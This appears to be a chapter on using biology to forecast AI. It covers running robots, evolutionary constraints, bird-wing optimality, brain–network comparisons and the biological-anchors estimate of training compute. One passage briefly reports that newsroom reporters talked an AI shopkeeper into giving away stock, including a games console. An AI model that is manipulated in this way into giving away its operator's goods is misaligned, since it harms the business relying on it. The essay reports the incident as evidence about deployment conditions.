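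$$\frac{16}{9.9 \times 9.81 \times 0.59} \approx 0.28.$$

*19 thoughts/ideas from the Cornell Ranger project* (Bhounsule, Cortell and Ruina, 2012) lists the robot's earlier walks, including one of 0.6 miles in December 2006 with a cost of transport (energy used per unit of weight and distance) of 1.6. Its builders therefore cut that figure almost six-fold in under five years.

Ranger's lowest cost of transport, 0.19, comes from a separate trial over five metres and is about 60% of Wilson's figure for a walking man. Burden and colleagues say that Ranger's cost of transport is half that of human walking, which is roughly true only of this best case. On the record walk, its cost of transport was slightly lower than Wilson's figure and 40% higher than Saibene and Minetti's. Ranger had excellent range on a smooth track but almost no robustness, and Burden and colleagues point out that a small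 rock could have made it fall. Its designers had also devoted 23% of its weight to batteries, more than double the share in typical four-legged robots.

### The case for integration

Burden and colleagues conclude by elimination that if a robot's parts are good but the whole robot runs poorly, the problem must lie in how the parts are put together. To support this, they imagine a runner built from the best of everything, which burns fat and has carbon-fibre bones, real muscle, sensors all over its body, fast wiring and an enormous brain. They suspect that even a simulated runner with unbreakable limbs, ideal motors and perfect information wouldn't come close to an animal's agility or robustness.

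They give four reasons why combining parts is hard:

1. Engineers lack good measures of agility and robustness, so they can't easily tell whether a change has helped.
2. Improving one part can make another worse.
3. A combination can behave in ways that none of its parts do alone.
4. There are far too many combinations to try them all.

HAMR-Jr, a robot modelled on a cockroach and small enough to sit on a penny, illustrates the second problem. According to CU Boulder's *Robots can't outrun animals (yet). A new study explores why*, it moves very quickly forwards and backwards but is worse at moving sideways or over bumps. Kaushik Jayaram, who helped to design it and co-wrote the review, says that engineers who optimise for forward speed may lose turning ability.

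The argument is plausible, but weaker than the table of parts, because it depends on what five experts suspect a simulation would show. "Integration" is also partly a name for whatever part of the gap the five subsystems don't explain. Some of the gap could come from unscored properties, such as a muscle's ability to fit any shape of limb. A better test would keep the parts the same, change only the design and the control software, and measure how much faster or steadier the robot became.

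### Running robots since 2024

Robots improved a lot in the two years after the review, at least on roads and tracks. In April 2025 Beijing held a half-marathon for humanoid robots and people. Only six of the 21 robots finished, according to Mukherjee's *Today I learned 21 humanoid robots ran a half marathon alongside humans* (2026). Operators had to guide the robots throughout, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026). The fastest robot took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds.

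More than 100 teams entered the second race, on 19 April 2026. Associated Press' *A Humanoid Robot Sprints to Victory in Beijing* (2026) gives the winning time as 50 minutes and 26 seconds, more than three times as fast as the year before. The men's world record was 57 minutes and 20 seconds. The winner, a robot called Lightning from the phone maker Honor, navigated the course by itself. About 40% of the robots did so, and people steered the rest by remote control.

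Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* reports that a remote-controlled Honor robot finished before the winner, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds. But the organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to about 58 minutes. They also let teams help their robots. Lightning hit a barricade and fell near the finish, and finished only after staff made adjustments, according to ECNS's *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half-marathon* (2026). BGR's *A Humanoid Robot From China Beat The World's Half-Marathon Record* describes teams picking fallen robots up off the road and one robot being carried away on a stretcher.

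Robots went on to beat human sprint records in August 2026 at the World Humanoid Robot Games, on an indoor track in Beijing. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong' in 100-meter final* (2026) reports that a robot called Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, compared with Usain Bolt's 9.58, and cleared 2.88 metres in a standing high jump. It also won the 400 metres in 38.15 seconds, almost five seconds faster than the human record. Global Times' *Tien Kung Ultra robot wins 1st gold medal* (2026) adds that another robot ran the 100 metres in 9.39 seconds, then lost its balance and crashed hard.

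Most of this progress is in some aspects of agility. The robots became much faster in a straight line and jumped higher, but neither event measured how sharply they could turn. People are also slow for animals of their size. In 2012 a cheetah at Cincinnati Zoo ran 100 metres in 5.95 seconds, so the review's claim that animals are faster than robots still holds, though no longer for humans.

The half-marathons are some evidence about range, but Ranger had walked three times as far on one charge fifteen years earlier. The advance was covering 21 kilometres quickly. Robustness improved least. Fewer robots broke down in 2026 than in 2025, but they ran on a prepared course with staff ready to lift them. A robot that crossed a boulder field alone, carrying a load, would be better evidence of robustness than another sprint record.

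The speed of the improvement fits the idea that builders already had good parts and were learning to combine them, but doesn't prove it, because the parts improved too. Du Xiaodi, an engineer on the winning team, named cooling and structural reliability among the technologies that could transfer from the race to industry. Either way, a forecaster who concluded from the animals' lead in 2024 that robots were decades away from human running speeds would have been wrong within two years.

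### Component tasks and whole jobs in AI

An AI system can likewise beat people on many separate tasks and still fail at a job that combines them, partly because errors accumulate. If a job has ten steps and the system gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all ten without a mistake only about 60% of the time ($0.95^{10}$), assuming that mistakes are independent and nobody catches them. Human workers also make mistakes, but they often notice and fix them, and tests of single steps seldom measure that skill.

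Another reason is that a test may cover only the part of the job that is easy to score. In August 2025 METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reported on 18 real tasks from two large open-source software projects. An agent built on the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote code that passed all the human-written tests in 38% of its attempts. None of the passing code that METR reviewed was ready to go into the project, because it had problems such as thin test coverage and poor formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 20 to 30 minutes to fix each piece. The sample was small, and the 38% is out of date because later models are much better programmers. The study is still good evidence that test scores can overstate how much of the job is done.

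But a forecaster can also underestimate AI by assuming that it must work in the same surroundings as a person. In the spring of 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Claude was good at finding suppliers, but it sold some goods below cost and lost money. For a second phase, which Anthropic described that December, the company used newer models and also changed the shop. It added stock records that included what each item had cost, a customer database and better search tools, and it made Claude check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop then mostly stopped losing money, but it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the changes to the shop rather than the newer models.

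Those arrangements didn't work everywhere. When *Wall Street Journal* reporters tried a version of the shop in their newsroom, they talked the AI into giving away stock, including a games console, and the shop lost hundreds of dollars. A forecast that "AI will be able to run a shop" has to specify whether customers will try to cheat it, what records and tools it will have, and who will step in when it makes a mistake. It also has to allow for how long it takes to change the surroundings. A company can add a stock database in a few days, but rewriting a hospital's procedures could take years, however capable the model is.

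## Finding out why biology and engineering agree or differ

The robots that now outrun people use electric motors, which no animal has. Animals grow all their parts from living cells, and cells can't wind copper wire into coils. Animals would lack electric motors whether or not motors were good for running, so the likelihood ratio is about one, and the absence of motors in animals isn't evidence that muscle is better for running.

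Likewise, before treating a difference between brains and AI systems as evidence about AI, a forecaster needs to know why the brain has the feature in question. If the reason is a constraint that only organisms face, the difference is not evidence about what intelligent work requires.

### Constraints that only organisms face

Every animal has to build itself from one cell. The human genome has about three billion letters of DNA, or six billion bits at two bits per letter. A human brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses. Even if the whole genome described the brain's wiring, there would be only one bit for every 17,000 synapses, so the genome can't contain a list of connections. It contains rules for growing them, and experience adjusts the result. A developer can save every weight of a trained network in a file and copy it, so much of the brain's machinery for growing connections may be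 irrelevant to AI.

Ancestry limits an animal's design too. *Linking Gait Dynamics to Mechanical Cost of Legged Locomotion* points out that true crabs have ten legs, insects have six and land vertebrates have four, apart from lineages that lost some, and it treats these numbers as limits on the mechanical solutions open to each group. Horses have four legs because their distant ancestors were fish with two pairs of fins, so an engineer shouldn't take the horse as evidence that four legs work better than some other number. *Developmental Principles* adds that the way embryos grow restricts which bodies can appear for natural selection to act on.

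The table applies this to some features of the brain.

| Feature of the brain | Why an organism has it | Whether AI developers face the same constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring that grows by rules | The animal starts as one cell | No, they can copy every weight |
| Repair while running | Nobody can switch the brain off and replace a part | Mostly no, because technicians can replace chips |
| Small size | Food was scarce and a big head is hard to give birth to | Only through the price of chips and electricity |
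| Parts inherited from older brains | Each generation changes little | Partly, because developers reuse old code and data |
| Few long connections | Long fibres take up space, energy and time | Yes, long wires are costly on chips too |

The need to limit long connections is the only constraint here that brains and computers clearly share. If parts that exchange a lot of information sit close together in both, physics is the likely reason. For the other features, a forecaster should expect AI to differ from the brain, even if the brain's design is excellent for an animal.

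### Evolution as a tinkerer

In *Evolution and Tinkering*, the French biologist François Jacob (1977) argued that natural selection works more like a tinkerer than like an engineer, the common comparison. An engineer has a plan, and materials and machines made for the job, while a tinkerer makes something usable from string, bits of wood and old cardboard. Natural selection, similarly, can only rework what organisms already have. Jacob cited Darwin's examples of the imperfect results, such as the bee that dies from using its sting.

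Jacob also argued that as objects become more complex, history explains more about them and physical constraints explain less. If he was right, many of the brain's features are accidents of evolutionary history, and a forecaster can't tell which ones by looking.

Evolution reuses old parts, but such a process can still produce something very good after enough attempts, so the brain need not be badly designed. *Comparison Between the Work of Synthetic Biologists and the Action of Evolution* distinguishes Darwin, who used the comparison with tinkering to describe how evolution proceeds, from Jacob, who connected it with imperfection.

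AI only partly fits the engineer's side of Jacob's comparison, because training, like evolution, searches in small steps and could produce tangled designs. But a half-trained network doesn't have to survive and reproduce as an organism does, and developers can start again from random weights, whereas a species can't start over.

### Bostrom and Sandberg's test

*The Wisdom of Nature* (Bostrom and Sandberg, 2008) proposes a way to decide when people can hope to improve on nature. It concerns drugs and other interventions to enhance human beings. Bostrom and Sandberg say that anyone proposing such an intervention should first explain why, if the result would be an improvement, we haven't already evolved to be that way. They accept three kinds of explanation.

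1. The trade-offs have changed. Evolution suited people to life as hunter-gatherers, and some of the costs that mattered then matter less now.
2. Evolution was selecting for something else. Even a perfect design for surviving and reproducing may be a poor design for what we want.
3. Evolution lacked the means. People have tools and materials that no organism could have used.

A bigger brain is a good example of a changed trade-off. Plentiful food and caesarean sections have made two of the drawbacks Kokotajlo listed, energy use and difficult births, less serious. The brain's share of the body's energy use is especially high early in life, at about 60% in newborns, according to figures Bostrom and Sandberg cite.

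Memory illustrates a difference in goals, since evolution favoured memories that helped people survive, while a law firm wants exact copies of contracts. Signal speed illustrates a difference in means, since no animal grows copper wire, which carries signals more than a million times faster than the roughly 120 metres a second of the fastest nerve fibres.

Sleep is harder to interpret. Bostrom and Sandberg were cautious about drugs that keep people awake, because sleep does more than save energy and scientists understand its other functions poorly. A forecaster should be just as cautious about drawing conclusions from the fact that AI doesn't sleep. If sleep mainly saves energy, that fact doesn't matter. If sleep also helps the brain store new memories without damaging old ones, it serves a function that AI developers still struggle to provide.

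The test was designed for interventions in a working human body, which can easily backfire. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) still gives that danger as a reason to take the "wisdom of nature" seriously. AI developers aren't modifying a brain, so they don't risk breaking one. They also don't start with something that already works, so passing the test shows only that a better design than the brain could exist, not that anyone is close to finding it.

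It is also easy to make up an evolutionary explanation for any feature, so a forecaster should look for evidence that the constraint really operated. If the proposed constraint is scarce food, one check is to compare species, since animals that need a lot of energy and face easier mental tasks should have smaller brains. Bostrom and Sandberg cite bats that hunt in uncluttered surroundings as a case where this holds.

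### Why animals have no wheels

Wheels are a popular example of engineers doing what nature couldn't. No animal is known to travel on a wheel that turns on an axle, and biologists have two explanations for this.

One explanation for why animals don't have wheels is that evolution can't produce them. A living wheel would need blood vessels and nerves connecting it to the body, but these would twist as it turned. Wolchover's *Why Don't Any Animals Have Wheels?* quotes the biologist Richard Dawkins on how the vessels would tie themselves in knots. Half a wheel would also be useless, so natural selection wouldn't favour the early stages.

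The other explanation is that wheels wouldn't help most animals. Rolling resistance is five to eight times higher on medium to hard soil than on concrete, and ten to fifteen times higher on sand. A wheel may be unable to climb anything taller than about 40% of its height. After the Roman Empire collapsed and its roads decayed, people in much of the Middle East and North Africa gave up carts for camels.

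These explanations lead to different forecasts. If animals lack wheels because evolution can't produce them, their absence is no evidence against wheels, but if the reason is that wheels work badly on natural ground, it is a good reason to expect wheeled vehicles to have trouble there too.

Two exceptions help to separate them. Many bacteria swim by spinning a corkscrew-shaped filament with a rotary motor. A single bacterium needs no blood vessels, so this fits the idea that supplying a large wheel is a serious obstacle. A few larger animals roll their whole bodies, which requires no axle. The larvae of one beach-dwelling tiger beetle leap, somersault and let the wind roll them along. *Wind-Powered Wheel Locomotion, Initiated by Leaping Somersaults* attributes the rarity of such movement to wheels being hard to steer and needing smooth, hard ground with few obstacles. Rolling is rare even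 where no axle is needed, so terrain probably explains much of the absence of wheels.

People also needed the right surroundings. *Reconstructing the invention of the wheel using computational structural analysis and design* argues that mines helped people develop the wheel and axle. An early version couldn't turn corners, but it didn't need to in a mine.

Most AI developers use backpropagation to work out how each weight should change. It sends precise error signals backwards through the network, and neuroscientists haven't found the brain doing this in the same way. The reason may be that neurons can't do it, or that it would work badly for an animal that has to learn while it acts. Only the second would be a reason to expect backpropagation to work badly in AI systems that also learn while they act.

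### The 2026 study of bird wings

Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how close evolution comes to the best design when it finds a workable one. In *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, they compared real bird wings with artificial ones. They used a mathematical formula to describe the outline of each of 1,139 wings from 36 of the 41 living orders of birds, then changed the numbers in the formula to generate a grid of 506 wing shapes. They discarded 75 whose outlines crossed themselves and calculated how well the others should perform.

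The grid extends only 20% beyond the range of wing shapes found in real birds, although the University of Bristol press release *Most birds have not evolved optimal wing-shapes for flight, study finds* describes it as capturing all the shapes that could exist.

The researchers scored each wing shape on four measures. Long, narrow wings use less energy. Wings with more of their area towards the tip should turn more tightly. Wings that easily become unstable when they tilt allow sudden manoeuvres. Pointed tips reduce drag, while broad ones give more lift. For birds that need several of these qualities, the researchers ranked shapes by how well they combined them.

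| Group | Measure | Average shortfall from the best score |
|---|---|---|
| Hovering birds | Tight turning and agility | 3–6% |
| Birds that catch prey in the air | Tight turning, agility and broad tips | 10% |
| Penguins | Tight turning and agility | 16% |
| Albatrosses and other marine soarers | Long, narrow wings | 35% |
| Albatrosses and other marine soarers | Tight turning and pointed tips | 40% |

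Many birds, mainly perching birds such as sparrows, fell short on every measure and combination. The birds with the most demanding ways of flying tended to come closest to the best shapes. An albatross also has to land to nest, and longer wings would make landing and take-off harder. Glider builders, who can count on a runway, make much narrower wings.

The headline of Nautilus' *Most Bird Wings Aren't Optimized for Flight* (2026) overstates this finding. The "best" wing for saving energy is the narrowest on the grid, so a grid that included narrower wings would probably have made the albatross look worse. Walters and colleagues also describe a 35% shortfall in performance as 65% similarity in shape, but quite different shapes can perform equally well. They used flat outlines of fully spread wings and removed differences in size. A sparrow's flight performance may depend more on how it moves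 its wings than on their outline.

The result also holds for some insects. In *Morphological constraints in hymenopteran forewings limit flight efficiency optimization*, Fadel, Milla Carmona and colleagues (2025) used the same method on 298 wings of bees, wasps, ants and sawflies, and found that the wings clustered among shapes with only moderate performance.

The best bird is not necessarily a good model for an aircraft, because air behaves differently around small, slow wings than around large, fast ones. Lees, Dimitriadis and Nudds (2016), in *The influence of flight style on the aerodynamic properties of avian wings*, note that birds fly at lower Reynolds numbers than most aircraft, so the air's stickiness affects them more. Some differences between birds and aircraft therefore come from operating conditions and would remain even if evolution could build anything.

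For AI, the study is a modest reason to expect the brain to be closest to the best possible design at tasks where mistakes harmed our ancestors most. Vision is probably one of these tasks, unlike long multiplication. Computers overtook people at arithmetic decades before they could recognise a cat, which fits this expectation, but that was well known before the study, so it shouldn't count as a successful prediction.

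### When agreement is informative

The bird-wing study is also relevant to the opposite case, where separate searches arrive at the same solution. *Shape of Bird Wings Depends on Ancestors More Than Flight Style*, from the UT Jackson School of Geosciences, reports an earlier analysis of 105 kinds of bird, which concluded that ancestry shapes wings more than flight style does. If so, two birds might have similar wings just because they are related. Walters and colleagues disagree. They measured how closely wing shape follows the family tree and got 0.18, where 1 is what random drift would produce. The same calculation gave 0.93 on the earlier study's data, so the dispute is probably about which birds and which parts of the wing to include. If the new result is right, distantly related birds have similar wings because those shapes suit the way they fly.

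Agreement between biology and engineering is strong evidence that a problem favours a particular solution only if neither search copied the other. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that a problem strongly favours some solution. An independent search would find that solution 80% of the time if the problem favours it and 10% of the time if it doesn't. Finding it gives a likelihood ratio of 8 and raises her probability from 50% to 89%. Now suppose the engineers copied the solution from an animal, and would have kept it 90% of the time if the problem favoured it and 75% of the time if it didn't. The ratio is then 1.2, and her probability rises only to 55%. These numbers are invented, but copying weakens the evidence whenever it makes agreement likely whether or not the problem favours the solution.

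### Eyes and cameras

Octopuses and humans both have eyes with a lens, an adjustable pupil and a retina at the back. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had no more than simple light-sensitive spots. Both lineages inherited light-sensitive proteins and a gene called Pax6 that helps control eye development, so they weren't completely independent, but each developed its own lens.

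Human and octopus eyes both have a lens, but their retinas are wired differently. In humans, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot. In octopuses, they run behind the retina, so there is no blind spot. Both eyes have a lens because a focused image requires something like one, but the wiring can differ because its position has little effect on the image.

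Camera design was a third search, and it borrowed less from the eye than one might expect. People were projecting images into dark rooms through small holes long before they understood vision. In 1604 the astronomer Johannes Kepler explained that the eye forms an upside-down image on the retina, much as these rooms do on a wall. People used the camera to understand the eye, so the similarity between the two is good evidence that the problem favours this design.

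Designs other than the camera-like eye also work. Insects, for example, have compound eyes, made of many small units that point in different directions. But a compound eye as sharp as a human one would have to be about a metre wide, so a camera-like eye is the better design for a large animal that needs to see fine detail, though not for every animal.

Digital cameras also record red, green and blue light, roughly matching the three kinds of cone in the human retina. Manufacturers design them this way because people will look at the pictures, not because physics requires it. For a similar reason, AI developers train language models on human writing and then adjust them to suit human users. If a language model groups words as people do, that is partly because developers trained it to imitate them.

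### Convolutional networks

The convolutional network, the standard design for recognising images in the 2010s, was partly copied from the visual cortex. Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found cells in the visual cortex of cats that responded to an edge at one angle in one place, and other cells that still responded when the edge moved slightly. In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built a network with alternating layers based on these two kinds of cell. Yann LeCun and colleagues later trained similar networks to read handwritten digits.

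A convolutional network passes small filters across an image, using the same weights at every position. Later layers combine the results into larger patterns. This layout resembles the visual cortex, but that is weak evidence that vision requires it, because Fukushima deliberately modeled the layout on the cortex. A better argument, which doesn't rely on biology, is that a dog looks much the same in the left half of a photograph as in the right, so a network that reuses its weights doesn't have to learn about dogs separately for each position.

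The filters are more informative than the layout because training finds them. When researchers train a convolutional network on photographs, its first layer usually learns to detect edges at various angles, much like the cells that Hubel and Wiesel found. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field got similar edge detectors from a program without that layout, which only had to describe small patches of natural scenes using as few active elements as possible. This suggests that the structure of natural images leads to edge detectors.

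Since 2020 many developers have used vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with every other from the first layer. Given enough training data, these do as well as convolutional networks or better, so the copied layout is helpful but not necessary. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu et al., 2021) found that the early layers of transformers trained on enough images learned to direct much of their attention to nearby patches. Because nobody built this in, it is better evidence that local processing is useful than the layout of a convolutional network is.

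### How researchers compare networks with brains

Researchers have two common ways to measure whether a trained network resembles a brain beyond its first layer. One is brain predictivity. They show a monkey or a person a set of images and record the responses of neurons or small regions of the brain. They then give the same images to a network and record the activity of the units in one of its layers. For each neuron, they fit a weighted sum of those activities,

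$$\hat{y}_i = b + \sum_j w_j a_{ij},$$

where $a_{ij}$ is the activity of unit $j$ for image $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the predicted response, and $b$ and the weights $w_j$ are chosen to fit the recordings. They test the prediction on images that they left out of the fitting. A neuron's response varies even when the image stays the same, so they divide by the share of the variation that any model could predict. If the weighted sum predicts 30% of a neuron's variation and 60% is predictable in principle, the score is 50%.

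The other method is representational similarity analysis. For every pair of images, researchers calculate how different the brain's two response patterns are. They do the same for the network, then check whether the pairs that differ most in one also differ most in the other. With 92 images, there are $92 \times 91 / 2 = 4{,}186$ pairs. This method needs no fitting, and researchers don't have to decide which unit corresponds to which neuron.

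*Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (Yamins, Hong and colleagues, 2014) made these comparisons popular. James DiCarlo's laboratory had recorded neurons in the macaque inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising objects. The researchers trained a network only to recognise objects, yet its top layer predicted about half of the explainable variation in those neurons' responses. Models that recognised objects better generally predicted the responses better too. Apparently, a network could resemble a brain just by learning to do the same job.

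Later results complicated this. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, trained more than 600 models of different sizes. As the models and their training sets grew, their behaviour became more like that of primates, but their similarity to neural recordings levelled off, so making networks bigger doesn't seem to be enough to keep making them more like the visual cortex.

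The images used to train a network also affect how closely it matches the brain. In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, Raugel and colleagues (2025) varied the size of one kind of model, the length of its training and the type of image. All three affected how well the model matched recordings of people's brain activity, and the largest models trained longest on ordinary, human-centred photographs matched best. Doerig and colleagues (2025) found that a language model's numerical summaries of scene descriptions could predict activity in people's visual cortex while they looked at the scenes. This agreement is more surprising because the language model had never been trained on images, although people had written the descriptions.

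### Whether different models converge

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) went further and proposed that capable models are converging on a shared statistical picture of reality. One test used about a thousand captioned pictures. For each picture, it compared the ten others that a vision model treated as most similar with the ten nearest captions according to a language model. The overlap was larger for better language models and reached about 0.16, well above the roughly 0.01 expected by chance but still fewer than two neighbours in ten.

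The measure itself can also mislead. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that some similarity scores rise just because networks get wider or deeper. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared, but agreement about which items are close neighbours remained.

The models also aren't independent searches. Their developers use similar methods and much of the same internet data. If a hundred models agree, a forecaster should count them as far fewer than a hundred pieces of evidence. A stronger test would compare models whose designs and training data had little in common.

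### High scores without a shared mechanism

Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argued that good prediction scores are poor evidence that networks see as people do. In most photographs, an object's shape goes together with its texture, colour and background. Suppose that a brain recognises elephants by their outline and a network recognises them by their wrinkled skin. Both will distinguish elephants from teapots, so the network may predict the brain's responses well despite using a different feature. Testing whether they use the same features requires a controlled experiment that separates those features.

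In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues tested people and a standard convolutional network on pictures such as a cat covered in elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time and the network chose it 22% of the time. A prediction score based on ordinary photographs would not have revealed this difference.

Representational similarity analysis has the same weakness. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022) showed that two systems that respond to provably different features can get a high score if those features occur together in the test images. Comparisons of language models with the brain also have this problem. In 2021 Schrimpf and colleagues reported that the best language models predicted nearly all the explainable variation in some brain recordings of people reading sentences. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) re-examined such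 data using a common method of splitting it into training and test sets. They found that a trivial feature that recorded only which measurements were close together in time predicted the data better than the language models did.

Defenders of network models had two main replies. In *Let's move forward*, DiCarlo and colleagues (2023) said that a theory of vision has to start from actual images and make predictions that can be compared on common tests, which networks do and most psychological theories don't. Golan and colleagues (2023) argued that neural networks are a language for expressing many hypotheses, so one network's failure refutes only that network. Researchers have also reduced some of the failures. In 2023 Google reported a vision transformer with 22 billion weights that classified images by shape rather than texture 87% of the time.

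These are good reasons for neuroscientists to keep using networks, but they help a forecaster less. If networks can express almost any hypothesis about the brain, their general usefulness doesn't show that a particular AI system shares the brain's mechanism.

Some neuroscientists think the differences are now growing. In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) argued that as networks approached or passed human accuracy, they began to rely on visual features that primates don't use. Feather and colleagues (2023) tested for this kind of difference by creating artificial images and sounds that each produced almost the same activity in a network's late layers as a natural image or sound did. People often couldn't recognise them, and neither could other networks. So two networks can classify ordinary photographs the same way but differ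 in which changes to a photograph affect their classifications.

### What shared representations would support

Brains and networks that learn from similar images often come to represent those images in partly similar ways, even when nobody trained the network to match a brain. This is a reason to think that useful representations come at least partly from the world and the task, and that developers can get them without copying the cortex cell by cell. It is also some reason to hope that people will find recognisable concepts inside AI systems. The agreement is weaker on unusual inputs, where a forecaster who cares about safety would most like to rely on it.

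A network could match a brain's responses perfectly while using a thousand times more computation than the brain, or a thousand times less, because neither score includes energy, time or the number of operations.

Similar representations don't imply that two systems learned in the same way. They can reach them by different routes, much as octopuses and humans evolved similar eyes separately. The networks used in many of the early comparisons trained on about 1.2 million photographs that people had labelled, and went through the whole set dozens of times. A toddler learns to recognise dogs with far fewer labels.

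Similar representations are even weaker evidence about motives. The studies of vision measure how a system distinguishes what it sees, not how it responds. A wolf and a sheepdog probably see a sheep in much the same way, but the wolf hunts it and the sheepdog herds it.

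## Using the brain to estimate computing needs and dates

A forecaster who wants a date for transformative AI needs an amount of computation, and similar representations in brains and networks don't supply one. The usual approach takes the amount from the brain, in five steps:

1. Estimate how many operations per second the brain performs.
2. Adjust that figure for how much worse or better than nature engineers are likely to do.
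3. Convert it into the compute needed to train a model of that size.
4. Project how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms) developers will have each year.
5. Read off the year in which they will have enough.

Most of the argument about this method has concerned the first three steps, which involve the biology, but the largest error found so far was in the fourth.

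### Moravec's forecast of 1988

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, used a simple version of this method in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He started with the retina, because scientists understood its computations better than those of any other part of the brain, and scaled up to about $10^{13}$ operations per second for the whole brain. Based on the falling price of computing, he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030. The hardware forecast was good, and Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, dates the supercomputer to 2008.

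Yudkowsky also presents 2010 as Moravec's date for human-level AI, which would make the forecast a clear failure. Several commenters on the essay thought this was unfair. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that the 2010 passage is about hardware, and another reader found the phrase "Human equivalence in 40 years" in the book, which implies 2028. Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) again predicted only that cheap machines would have the necessary hardware in the 2020s.

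Moravec compared the brain with the computer that would run a finished program, but did not account for the training computation needed to produce that program. This omission matters a great deal for neural networks. A computer doing $10^{13}$ operations per second would need 32 years just to perform as many operations as a brain of that speed performs by age 32.

### How much computation a brain does

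Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of AI, had its analyst Joe Carlsmith study the brain's computation in 2020. He concluded that $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second would probably be enough to do what the brain does. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a long review by the blogger Scott Alexander (2022), gives the simplest route to the middle of that range. The brain has up to $10^{15}$ synapses, each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal does perhaps one FLOP of work:

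$$10^{15} \times 1 \times 1 = 10^{15}\ \text{FLOP per second}.$$

The brain may have only $10^{14}$ synapses, each firing as seldom as once every ten seconds, which gives the bottom of Carlsmith's range. The top of the range requires a hundred FLOP per signal, which could be right if a lot of computation happens inside the branches of a single neuron, as some research suggests.

Neurons don't do decimal arithmetic, so the figure is an estimate of the computing a machine would need to replace the brain. Moravec's estimate is low partly because he counted the operations an efficient program would need to do the retina's job, rather than every signal. Simulating every molecule would give a number far above $10^{17}$. The range is therefore wide partly because people disagree about which details of the brain matter, and better measurements of neurons wouldn't settle all of that disagreement.

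### From running a model to training one

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, wrote the best-known forecast based on his estimate, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). She asked when some project could afford to train transformative AI as a single model. She called the report a work in progress and asked people not to share its main charts widely.

She first raised the brain's figure from $10^{15}$ to $10^{16}$ FLOP to allow for inefficient engineering, assuming that the networks of 2020 used computation less well than a brain. She measured the model's computation per "subjective second", the time in which it handles as much information as a person does in one second. For a language model, that is about the time it takes to process three or four words.

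She then estimated the number of weights, or parameters. Typical networks do between 1 and 100 FLOP per weight each time they produce an output, and she expected a model working at human speed to produce between a tenth of an output and ten outputs a second. She chose about 30 FLOP per weight per second, so a model doing $10^{16}$ FLOP per second would have roughly $3 \times 10^{14}$ weights, similar to the number of synapses in the brain.

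Bigger networks need more training examples. Her formula for the training compute $C$ is

$$C = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha},$$

where $F$ is the computation per subjective second, $P$ is the number of weights, and $K$ and $\alpha$ come from experiments on how data needs grow with size. The last factor, $K P^{\alpha}$, is the number of examples. $H$ is the effective horizon, meaning how many subjective seconds of activity it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

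If a model is learning to answer customers' phone calls, the horizon is at most a few minutes, and probably much less, since a good reply often depends only on what the customer has just said. If it is learning to run a company, the horizon may be years. To see how much this matters, suppose that the model needs $10^{14}$ examples, a round number chosen for illustration. With a horizon of one second, training takes

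$$10^{16} \times 1 \times 10^{14} = 10^{30}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

It takes $10^{33}$ with a horizon of a thousand seconds (about 17 minutes) and $10^{36}$ with a horizon of a million seconds (about 12 days). Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible and called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Neuroscience can't narrow the range, because the horizon depends on the job and how developers train the model.

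### The six anchors

Cotra split the horizon into three ranges and treated each as a separate hypothesis. She added three other ways to estimate a training requirement from biology. The table gives the medians reported by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI.

| Anchor | What it takes from biology | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's total computation from birth to 32 | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
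| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | The brain's computation per second | $10^{32}$ | 15–20% |
| Genome | The brain's computation per second and the size of the human genome | $10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 12 days | The brain's computation per second | $3 \times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 32 years | The brain's computation per second | $10^{37}$ | 15–20% |
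| Evolution | The computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history | $10^{41}$ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six anchors are too low. Epoch AI gives the short horizon 15% and the long one 20%, while Astral Codex Ten gives them 20% and 15%. Both give the three neural network anchors 65% in total, so most of the probability goes to anchors based on the brain's computation per second.

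The genome anchor assumes that a model needs about as many weights as the human genome has bytes, roughly 750 million, because evolution searched among compact genomes that grow into brains. This assumption is hard to defend. Alexander noted that one Japanese plant has a genome fifty times the size of ours, and that much of the human genome relates to organs such as the kidney.

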